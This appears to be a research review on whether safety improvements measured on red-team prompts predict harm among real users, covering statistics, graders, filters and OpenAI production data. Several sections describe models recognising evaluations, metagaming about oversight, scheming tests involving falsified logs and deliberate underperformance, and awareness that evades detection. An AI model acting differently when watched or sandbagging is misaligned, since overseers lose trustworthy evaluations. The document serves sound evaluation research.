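Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, separate runs of GPT-5.2 read whole conversations and classified each as real use or a test. Second, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, which examines whether a model behaves well rather than how capable it is. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will score or oversee the answer.

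| Conversations | Classified as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests (covertly pursuing unwanted goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests (gaming the scoring of a task) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Three further sets of coding and research questions had detection rates of 99% to 100%. The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, and many of its false alarms in production came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. These rates show that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it does so unprompted while answering.

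The gap may be smaller for red-team requests for harmful answers, which none of these tests used. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) counted how often an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, stated in its reasoning that a prompt was an evaluation. It did so for 14% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 7.5% of those in StrongREJECT, two standard collections, compared with 9.5% of WildChat conversations. The rate was much higher only on a set of jailbreaks, at 29.5%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that another model stated such awareness about as often on safety tests as on deployment prompts, except on jailbreaks.

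Some tests may be impossible to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A model with this information could reasonably infer from the task alone that it may be in a test.

### What awareness does to the ratio

If models recognise that they are being tested, both measured rates of harmful answers can be distorted without changing the ratio between them. Suppose both models recognise every red-team prompt as a test, and this halves their harmful answers. The measured rates of 30% and 6% would then have been 60% and 12% without that recognition. The risk ratio is 0.2 in both cases, but the measured risk difference is 24 percentage points instead of 48.

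The ratio fails to carry over if the fine-tune changes how often the model recognises a test or how it responds when it does. In an extreme case, the new model recognises 80% of the red-team prompts and never answers those harmfully, but answers the rest harmfully as often as the old model. Harmful answers fall from 30% to 6%, as in the running example. If the new model mistakes 5% of users' dangerous conversations for tests, harmful answers to users fall only from 40 to 38 per 100,000, a ratio of 0.95.

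A model's measured safety and its awareness of being tested sometimes rise together. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust against misuse than Sonnet 4.6, and that it was significantly more likely than earlier models to express awareness of being evaluated. The two changes may be unrelated, but the improvement on the tests alone doesn't show whether they are.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Models may become more careful after any hint that the answer matters,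 whether or not they think they are being tested.

Recognizing a test can also make a model more harmful. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared two kinds of remark in Qwen3-32B's reasoning: that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning contained the first kind than when it contained the second. When the researchers inserted remarks of each kind into reasoning that had contained neither, 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. A test can therefore overstate or understate harm, depending on which kind of remark it elicits.

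Other studies have found little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated awareness changed open reasoning models' answers slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%.

### Awareness that a model doesn't state

How often a model says it is being evaluated is only a lower bound on how often it recognizes an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues report that the UK institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share in which the model mentioned an evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

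Researchers therefore look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. To test this approach, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They tried to predict the § from the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared. None of the three families of methods they tried predicted it reliably.

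The measured rate of stated awareness also depends on how researchers score it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had GPT-5.4 score the same answers under two sets of instructions. For the fully trained versions of one family of models, GPT-5.4 found some awareness in 3% to 6% of answers under the strict instructions and in 57% to 67% under the loose ones. The difference arose mostly because the loose instructions counted remarks about playing an assigned role.

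Another approach is to suppress the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Cooperation with misuse rose modestly, which suggests that the ordinary tests were somewhat too favourable. But Anthropic noted that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and that the model may also do this with real users. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises the further problem that the suppressed signals may overlap with those that produce refusals, so suppressing them could make a model more compliant even if awareness played no role.

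### Anti-scheming training

The effect of a model's awareness of being tested is hardest to separate from a real improvement when training teaches the model to think about rules and oversight. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The test scenarios gave models chances to misbehave covertly, for example by falsifying a log to avoid a penalty or deliberately failing a test because a high score would block the model's release.

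Donnelly and colleagues also edited the models' reasoning, and report that adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed the rate of covert actions. Awareness of evaluation therefore affected behaviour on these tests, so further evidence is needed before crediting the whole drop in covert actions after training to better conduct.

A developer can estimate how much of a drop in harm comes from awareness of being tested by removing thoughts about testing from both the old and the new model's reasoning, then recalculating the risk ratio. If the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reduction shrinks from 80% to 40%, so half of it depended on stated awareness. The true share could be larger, since unstated awareness would remain.

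*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up on OpenAI's research blog, covers the ordinary training of o3 rather than the anti-scheming training. While o3 was learning to solve harder problems, before any safety training, its stated awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Awareness can therefore grow between two versions of a model even without training on alignment tests.

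The researchers also compared o3 late in that stage with the version that OpenAI released after safety training. On the log scenario, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, a risk ratio of 0.007, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On a scenario that rewarded deliberate failure, however, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, a risk ratio of about 6.4, and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

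### Filters on the output

Many developers run the model with a filter, a separate program that blocks answers it classifies as harmful. Two products can differ only in this filter. For example, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Anthropic's Fable and Mythos as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable.

The effect of a filter on the risk ratio depends on which harmful answers it catches. The table assumes that the fine-tune fixes four in five of the old model's harmful answers and adds none:

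| Filter | Red-team set, old → new model | Users, per 100,000 turns | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 6% | 40 → 8 | 0.2 |
| Blocks 90% of all harmful answers | 3% → 0.6% | 4 → 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Blocks 95% of those the fine-tune fixes and half of the rest | 4.2% → 3% | 5.6 → 4 | 0.71 |
| Blocks half of those the fine-tune fixes and 95% of the rest | 12.3% → 0.3% | 16.4 → 0.4 | 0.02 |

A filter that blocks 90% of all harmful answers leaves the risk ratio at 0.2 but cuts the risk difference to a tenth, from 24 percentage points to 2.4 on the red-team set and from 32 to 3.2 per 100,000 among users. The odds ratio on the red-team set rises from 0.15 to almost 0.2, close to the risk ratio, because harm is now rare there too.

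The third filter mostly blocks answers that the fine-tune would also fix, an overlap that seems likely when a developer trains both on the same known kinds of harm. Of the 40 harmful answers per 100,000 turns, the fine-tune would fix 32, but the filter already blocks all but 1.6 of those. The filter lets through 4 of the other 8, which the fine-tune doesn't fix. Adding the fine-tune to this filter therefore prevents only 1.6 harmful answers per 100,000 turns, even though the fine-tune works as well as before. The filter in the last row complements the fine-tune, so the ratio is better than in the test.

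In general, let *r* be the risk ratio without a filter, *a* the share of fixable harmful answers that the filter lets through, and *c* the share of the others that it lets through. The ratio with the filter is

*r* · *c* / [(1 − *r*) · *a* + *r* · *c*]

This equals *r* only if *a* and *c* are equal, or if *r* is 0 or 1. A developer can estimate *a* and *c* by running the filter on both models' harmful answers to the test prompts.

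An easy mistake is to multiply a ratio measured without a filter by a baseline measured with one. If the logs contain only the answers that users received, the baseline with the third filter is 5.6 harmful answers per 100,000. Multiplying that by the unfiltered ratio of 0.2 predicts 1.1 per 100,000, but the true figure is 4.

Some products replace a blocked answer with one from another model instead of refusing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on roughly 8% of the tasks in one set of capability tests. One testing company counted the older model's answers in its results, while another published scores both with and without them. A developer measuring harm needs to count these replacement answers because users read them. If the old and new products hand the same requests to the same older model, its harmful answers add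 the same amount to both products' harm rates. This leaves the risk difference unchanged but moves the risk ratio towards 1.

### Repeated attempts

A test usually counts harmful answers per attempt, but someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts per user | At red-team rates, old → new model | Risk difference | Risk ratio | At traffic rates, old → new model | Risk ratio |
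|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% → 6% | −24.0 points | 0.20 | 0.04% → 0.008% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 83.2% → 26.6% | −56.6 points | 0.32 | 0.20% → 0.04% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 99.9% → 71.0% | −28.9 points | 0.71 | 0.80% → 0.16% | 0.20 |
| 100 | nearly 100% → 99.8% | −0.2 points | 1.00 | 3.9% → 0.8% | 0.20 |

At red-team rates, the old model's chance of giving at least one harmful answer soon approaches 100% as attempts are repeated, while the new model's chance keeps climbing. The risk difference therefore grows at first and then shrinks, and the risk ratio approaches 1. Harmful answers are so rare at traffic rates that 20 attempts multiply both models' chances by almost 20, and the ratio stays near 0.2.

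The low average rate among users can be misleading, because the 40 harmful answers per 100,000 turns might all come from the one turn in 750 that is as provocative as a red-team prompt. If one user in 750 makes such a request 20 times, and nobody else receives a harmful answer, about 133 users per 100,000 will get at least one harmful answer with the old model and about 95 will with the new one. That ratio is 0.71, the same as on the red-team set.

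Repeated attempts are rarely independent, which favours the fine-tune. Suppose the old model always fails on 30% of prompts, the new model always fails on 6%, and neither ever fails on the rest. Repeating a prompt then changes nothing, so the per-user ratio of new to old failures stays at 0.2 after any number of attempts.

The total number of harmful answers also keeps the original ratio. On average, twenty attempts at red-team rates produce six harmful answers from the old model and 1.2 from the new one. This total is the better measure for insults, since each one does some damage. For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, a single answer may be enough to help them, so the developer should count the users who get at least one.

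### Instructions, long conversations and tools

Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, compared with using no system prompt.

A system prompt can help one model more than another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a trial of four such setups on three leading models. Instructions to help users verify answers raised one model's score for that behaviour to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. In the running example, if instructions halved the old model's harm but did not change the fine-tune's, the red-team rates would be 15% and 6%, giving a risk ratio of 0.4 and a difference of 9 points.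 Testing both models with the system prompt that users will get avoids this error.

In long conversations, one harmful answer can lead to more. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* describes models that take an unsafe position early in a long dialogue and defend it until the end. The number of harmful answers is then the number of runs of harmful answers times their average length. Ten runs of four answers each would account for the 40 harmful answers per 100,000 turns. If the fine-tune prevents eight of the runs and the other two stay the same length, 8 harmful answers remain and the risk ratio is 0.2, as a test of first answers would predict. If the other two runs become twice as long, 16 harmful answers remain and the risk ratio is 0.4.

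A model with tools faces situations that don't arise in a chat test. A model that edits files or sends messages may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A test in which every tool works leaves out those failures. A fine-tune that only changes what the model writes to users might have a risk ratio of 0.2 for harmful answers and 1, meaning no reduction, for harmful actions.

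### Users who rephrase or leave

When a model is fine-tuned to refuse more often, some users rephrase their refused requests and try again. The new model therefore receives a greater number of dangerous requests than the old one did from the same people.

Suppose all the harm to users comes from requests that the old model answers harmfully 30% of the time and the new one 6%. After each refusal, nine in ten users try again with the same chance of success, and they stop once they get a harmful answer. With the old model, they make 2.7 attempts on average and 81% eventually succeed. With the new one, they make 6.5 attempts and 39% succeed. The risk ratio is 0.2 per attempt but 0.48 per user. A group of users who received 40 harmful answers from the old model would receive about 19 from the new one, rather than the 8 expected from the per-attempt ratio. The ratio per user would be 0.2 if everyone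 gave up after the first refusal and 1 if nobody ever gave up.

People with harmless requests may also leave if the new model refuses them too often. If their leaving removes 10,000 of 100,000 turns, the same 8 harmful answers occur in 90,000 turns, and the rate rises from 8 to 8.9 per 100,000. Developers should therefore report the number of harmful answers as well as the rate.

Replaying past conversations with the new model can't fully capture these reactions. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This suggests that adaptation had little effect on the overall rates they tracked, though it could still matter for a category in which a few persistent users cause most of the harm. A developer can measure the effect of adaptation directly by randomly assigning users, rather than individual turns,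 to the old or new model and comparing how many in each group receive a harmful answer.

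## How grading errors and rare events affect each measure

Even if a developer randomly assigns real users to the old and new models, each group's measured harm rate depends on a grader that makes mistakes. A few mistakes hardly matter on red-team prompts, where many answers are harmful, but harmful answers to real users are so rare that the grader's false alarms can outnumber them.

### The observed rate

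Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. If the true harmful rate is *p*, the observed rate is

*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the false-positive rate is 20 per 100,000, and the true risk ratio is 0.2 in both populations:

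| | True rate, old → new model | Observed rate, old → new model | Observed risk ratio | Risk difference, true and observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 30% → 6% | 27.0% → 5.4% | 0.20 | −24 and −21.6 points |
| Users, per 100,000 turns | 40 → 8 | 56.0 → 27.2 | 0.49 | −32 and −28.8 |

A developer who compared the observed ratios would conclude that the relative reduction fell from 80% on test prompts to 51% among users, although the true relative reduction is the same in both populations.

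False positives add almost 20 per 100,000 to both models' observed rates. They cancel when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, so the difference is only about a tenth too small, because the grader misses some harm. But false positives distort the ratio, because they make up most of the new model's small observed rate. With this grader, even a fine-tune that removed all harm would have an observed ratio of 20/56, or 0.36, instead of 0. The odds ratio has the same problem, because it nearly equals the risk ratio when harm is rare.

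If a grader misses the same share of harmful responses in both groups and never flags a harmless one, the observed risk ratio is correct but the risk difference is not. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) describes this as a well-known result in epidemiology.

Published graders often have far more false positives than 20 per 100,000. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) checked a grader against human labels on 624 answers to jailbreak prompts. The grader missed 3 of 366 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe ones, or 2.3%. At that rate, the grader would wrongly flag about 2,300 of every 100,000 user turns, and an 80% reduction in harm would look like a reduction of about 1%. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model graders on conversations with AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%.

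These figures come from material that is hard to grade. A grader is much less likely to flag a pasta recipe, so its false-positive rate among users is probably lower. That rate also can't be much above 27.2 per 100,000, because the grader flags only 27.2 of every 100,000 answers from the new model. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the true risk ratio must lie between 0 and 0.49.

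### Correcting the rates with hand labels

If people label a sample of answers by hand, the developer can estimate *s* and *f* and solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In a risk ratio, the denominators cancel:

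*p*₁ / *p*₀ = (new observed rate − *f*) / (old observed rate − *f*)

In the example, this is 7.2/36, or 0.2. The developer doesn't need to know the sensitivity, but does need a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. If the estimate from the hand-labelled sample is 15 per 100,000 instead of 20, the corrected ratio is 0.30. If it is 25, the ratio is 0.07, and any estimate above 27.2 gives a negative harm rate.

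It takes about 300,000 hand-labelled harmless answers to estimate a false-positive rate of 20 per 100,000 to within 5 per 100,000, with 95% confidence. On red-team prompts, a few hundred labels can be enough. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels give a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but 10 points is 250 times the users' baseline. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labelling between harmless and harmful answers. With the figures for users, the rule calls for labelling about 80 harmless answers for every harmful one.

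Reading only the flagged answers takes much less work. In a million user turns from each model, the grader would flag about 560 answers from the old model and 272 from the new one. Human readers would confirm about 360 and 72 of these as harmful, which gives the correct ratio of 0.2 after 832 readings. The vaccine paper credits Lawrence and Greenwald with the similar idea of a screening programme that removes false cases of disease. The method still works only if the grader catches the same share of harmful answers from both models.

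The developer has to repeat this reading for each model and each population, because about 99.9% of the flags on the old model's red-team answers are correct, compared with 64% among its users and 26% among the new model's users. Lee and colleagues simulated what happens when the hand-labelled data and the test data contain different shares of good answers. Of the five estimators they compared, only the correction based on *s* and *f* remained unbiased. But they assumed that *s* and *f* were the same in both sets of data. That assumption is doubtful for red-team prompts and user traffic, since a harmless answer about explosives is easier to mistake for a harmful one than a harmless answer about spreadsheets is.

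To find harm that the grader missed, people also have to read some unflagged answers, nearly all of which are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes how a content platform handles a similar problem by sampling risky items more often and giving each one less weight to compensate. A developer could read one in ten of the unflagged answers that a classifier rates as risky and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each harmful answer found would then count as 10 in the first group and as 10,000 in the second. The estimate is right on average, but finding a single harmful answer in the second group could change it greatly.

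Some developers only need to know whether harm is below a limit. For this, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the formula for the observed rate to the limit. With this grader, a limit of 10 harmful answers per 100,000 becomes an observed rate of 29 per 100,000.

### When the grader treats the two models differently

The corrections above become unreliable if a fine-tune changes how easily the grader recognises harm. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) calls this kind of error differential, meaning that the treatment affects the measurement other than through the true outcome.

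The style of a refusal can bias graders. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 model graders pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The graders should have called every pair a tie, but nine tended to rate the apologetic version as safer, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. When the graders compared answers from two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. These graders are now old, and they chose the safer of two answers instead of labelling each one.

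Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested graders that label single answers. They had a model rewrite 100 answers as stories, which left the human labels unchanged. The share of harmful answers missed rose from 12% to 36% for one grader and from 2% to 12% for another, while a third grader did slightly better. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that simple keyword graders tend to count an answer as a refusal just because it contains a stock disclaimer.

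Suppose a fine-tune teaches the model to apologize before giving the same harmful answers. If the grader detects 90% of the old model's harmful answers but only 45% of the new model's, the observed risk ratio on red-team prompts is about 0.5, although harm hasn't changed. Without false positives, the ratio among users would also be 0.5. Both ratios would be wrong, so agreement between them doesn't show that the grader detects both models' harmful answers at the same rate.

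Differences in false positives between the two models distort the measured effect more among users than on test prompts. Suppose the fine-tune cuts the true rate of harm from 40 to 8 per 100,000, but the new model explains at length why some requests are dangerous, and the grader mistakes some of these explanations for harmful answers. If this raises the false-positive rate from 20 to 60 per 100,000, the observed rate rises from 56 to 67, so the new model looks worse than the old one.

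Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two graders marked biology answers from the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and both were much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 22 to 33 points. A method that used separate hand labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

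Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's *J*, which is *s* + (1 − *f*) − 1, for each model, and the difference between the two values. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. These values give a useful warning on red-team prompts but a poor one on user traffic. In the example where the new model looks worse, *J* is 0.8998 for the old model and 0.8994 for the new one, a difference of only 0.0004.

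### Small counts and zeros

Even with a perfect grader, rare harm leaves few events to count. If *a* harmful answers come from the old model and *b* from the new one in equally large samples, an approximate 95% interval runs from the observed ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

*k* = exp(1.96 · √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

With 40 and 8 harmful answers in 100,000 turns each, *k* is about 2.1 and the interval is 0.09 to 0.43. With 300 and 60 harmful answers to a thousand red-team prompts, the interval narrows to 0.15 to 0.26, because precision depends on the number of harmful answers and hardly at all on the number of turns. The formula treats the two samples as independent, so it usually overstates the uncertainty somewhat if both models answered the same conversations.

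False positives widen the interval further. In a sample of 100,000 turns, the grader flags about 27 answers from the new model, and that number typically varies by about 5 in either direction by chance. Subtracting the expected 20 false positives leaves about 7 true positives, so an error of 5 is most of the estimate.

The formula fails when the new model gives no harmful answers, because 1/*b* is undefined. Suppose the old model gives four harmful answers and the new one none. If the models were equally safe, each harmful answer would be equally likely to come from either model, and all four would come from the old one 1 time in 16. An exact 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0 to about 1.5, so the data don't rule out an increase in harm.

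Researchers often avoid zeros by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to each count. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces *K* events in *N* turns with the rate

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

If there are four events in 100,000 turns without the intervention and none in 100,000 turns with it, the smoothed ratio is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. Laplace smoothing, another common method, adds 1 to each count and 2 to each total, and gives 0.2. The estimated reduction is therefore 89% or 80%, depending on the smoothing. With counts of 40 and 8, the two methods nearly agree, giving 0.21 and 0.22.

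Smoothing can also create an apparent effect when no harm was observed. If neither model gives a harmful answer in 100,000 turns from the old model and 300,000 from the new one, the Jeffreys ratio is 0.33 only because the sample sizes differ. Smoothing keeps the calculation finite but adds no information about harm that the samples missed. In Williams and colleagues' extremism category, three earlier models had no failures on the hard prompts. The forecast for the next model, based on these smoothed zeros, was 0.1 failures per 100,000 turns, but the rate in production was 4.6.

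Even a large audit can miss very rare harms. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 turns. They calculated that, if there were up to ten new kinds, the audit would have a 95% chance of finding every one that occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. If a fine-tune introduced a new harm at a rate of 1 per 100,000 turns, the harm would occur about seven times in such a sample and could go unnoticed.

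### Estimating harm too rare to appear in a sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use each test prompt's probability of drawing a harmful answer to predict harmful answers across far more prompts. They estimate this probability for, say, 1,000 prompts and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 100,000 should reach. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

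They tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by tracking the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Forecasts of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. With 1,000 test prompts, forecasts of the chance that at least one answer would contain the sentence were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In a smaller experiment that checked whole answers for a key word, the typical error in the highest probability was a factor of 1.5.

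All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same population, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't study shifts between the two. The method extends a result from a few red-team prompts to many red-team prompts, but not to users.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use less computation to estimate the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer has a weight of 1/1,000. If 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and each has this weight, the estimate for the original model is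 1 in 10,000.

On five small open models, this technique, called importance sampling, generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Some of its estimates were far below 1 in a million, too low to check with 10,000 ordinary answers. An estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the risk when users ask the same thing in other words. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance after another model innocently rephrased the question.

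Grading errors can also inflate the share of requests that appear to get at least one harmful answer over many runs. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of harmful requests when asked each one 10,000 times, compared with 1.6% when it gave only its most likely answer. But a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers to the same prompt, if its errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attacks which generate many candidate answers can accumulate false positives in this way.

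### From a rare rate to a rare effect

In principle, a developer can use either method on both models and divide the results. If both estimates are too high by the same factor, the error cancels. But an 80% reduction is a factor of five, and Jones and colleagues' estimates of the chance of at least one harmful answer were typically off by a factor of about 20, so the errors would have to cancel almost completely for the ratio to be reliable.

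In their closest test of a comparison, they used forecasts to predict which of two models that wrote attack prompts would find the more effective attack for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true difference was more than a factor of 100. This suggests that extrapolation can detect very large effects more reliably than smaller ones, although the test compared attackers rather than models before and after fine-tuning.

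Importance sampling is more promising for estimating an effect, because the developer can estimate both models' probabilities on the same prompts without extrapolating. The developer would need a good unsafe version of each model. If the fine-tune makes the new model harder to alter, its unsafe version may never produce the harmful answers that matter, and the estimate will be too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem with methods that search for rare inputs. They often find no example of the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. If that happened only for the new model, the risk ratio would be zero and the fine-tune would appear to eliminate the harm.

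When it works, importance sampling could reveal the few harmless answers that a fine-tune makes harmful, which ordinary red-team tests usually miss. If the old model answers certain prompts harmfully one time in 10,000, a fine-tune that fixes 80% of harmful answers but makes one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful has a risk ratio of 1.2 on those prompts. To detect this increase, researchers would need a grader with a false-positive rate well below 1 in 10,000 on those prompts, or people to check the answers that the grader flags.

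## Safety changes measured on hard prompts and in production

OpenAI has published harm rates for the same models on hard prompts and among ChatGPT users. Williams and colleagues list both rates for nine categories of disallowed content and four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their figures show whether the change on hard prompts would have predicted the change among users for the three releases after GPT-5.

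### Three releases and nine kinds of harm

The hard prompts are OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, taken from earlier models' failures. The production rates come from about 200,000 conversations with each of the first three models and 700,000 with GPT-5.4, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. All four are "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Other models graded the answers in both settings. OpenAI had changed its graders since GPT-5's launch, so the researchers recalculated GPT-5's rates on the hard prompts to make them comparable with the later models' rates.

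The table compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2. We calculated the ratios and differences from the published rates. "Wrongdoing" means help with illegal conduct, and "violence" means graphic depictions of violence.

| Category | Hard prompts, old → new | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Production per 100,000 turns, old → new | Risk ratio | Risk difference per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% | 0.10 | −7.8 points | 9.4 → 7.2 | 0.77 | −2.2 |
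| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 0.13 | −13.8 points | 38.0 → 17.8 | 0.47 | −20.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% | 0.47 | −8.6 points | 23.6 → 13.2 | 0.56 | −10.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% | 0.51 | −2.0 points | 19.7 → 24.9 | 1.26 | +5.2 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 0.59 | −2.7 points | 53.0 → 88.7 | 1.67 | +35.7 |
| Violence | 14.5% → 9.1% | 0.63 | −5.4 points | 11.3 → 11.4 | 1.01 | +0.1 |
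| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% | 0.65 | −10.4 points | 70.4 → 56.0 | 0.80 | −14.4 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% | 0.65 | −2.5 points | 5.5 → 5.0 | 0.91 | −0.5 |
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | undefined | 0 | 2.0 → 0.8 | 0.40 | −1.2 |

In all eight categories with failures on the hard prompts, the failure rate fell proportionally more on those prompts than in production. In three of the eight, the production rate didn't fall at all. Multiplying GPT-5.1's 38 hateful answers per 100,000 by the ratio of the two models' hard-prompt failure rates gives a forecast of 5 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 17.8.

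The risk difference and the odds ratio predict the production results less well than the risk ratio. Even the smallest reduction on the hard prompts, 2 percentage points, is far larger than any of the production rates. The odds ratios (0.11 for hate) would have predicted even larger falls than the risk ratios.

Some of the gaps could be due to chance. In the production samples, GPT-5.1 gave only about 11 unsafe answers about self-harm and GPT-5.2 about 10, so the approximate 95% interval for the production ratio is 0.4 to 2.1, which includes the hard-prompt ratio of 0.65. The production intervals exclude the hard-prompt ratio in four categories: hate (0.31 to 0.70), sexual content involving minors (0.38 to 1.5), violent wrongdoing (0.83 to 1.9) and other sexual content (1.3 to 2.1). These intervals don't account for chance variation in the hard-prompt results, so they somewhat overstate the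 evidence that the ratios differ.

The next table gives the ratios for the other two releases. The differences are in brackets, in percentage points for hard prompts and per 100,000 turns for production.

| Category | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1, hard prompts | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1, production | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4, hard prompts | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.67 (+7.8) | 3.92 (+7.0) | 3.78 (+2.5) | 1.71 (+5.1) |
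| Hate | 1.36 (+4.2) | 3.33 (+26.6) | 2.71 (+3.6) | 2.19 (+21.2) |
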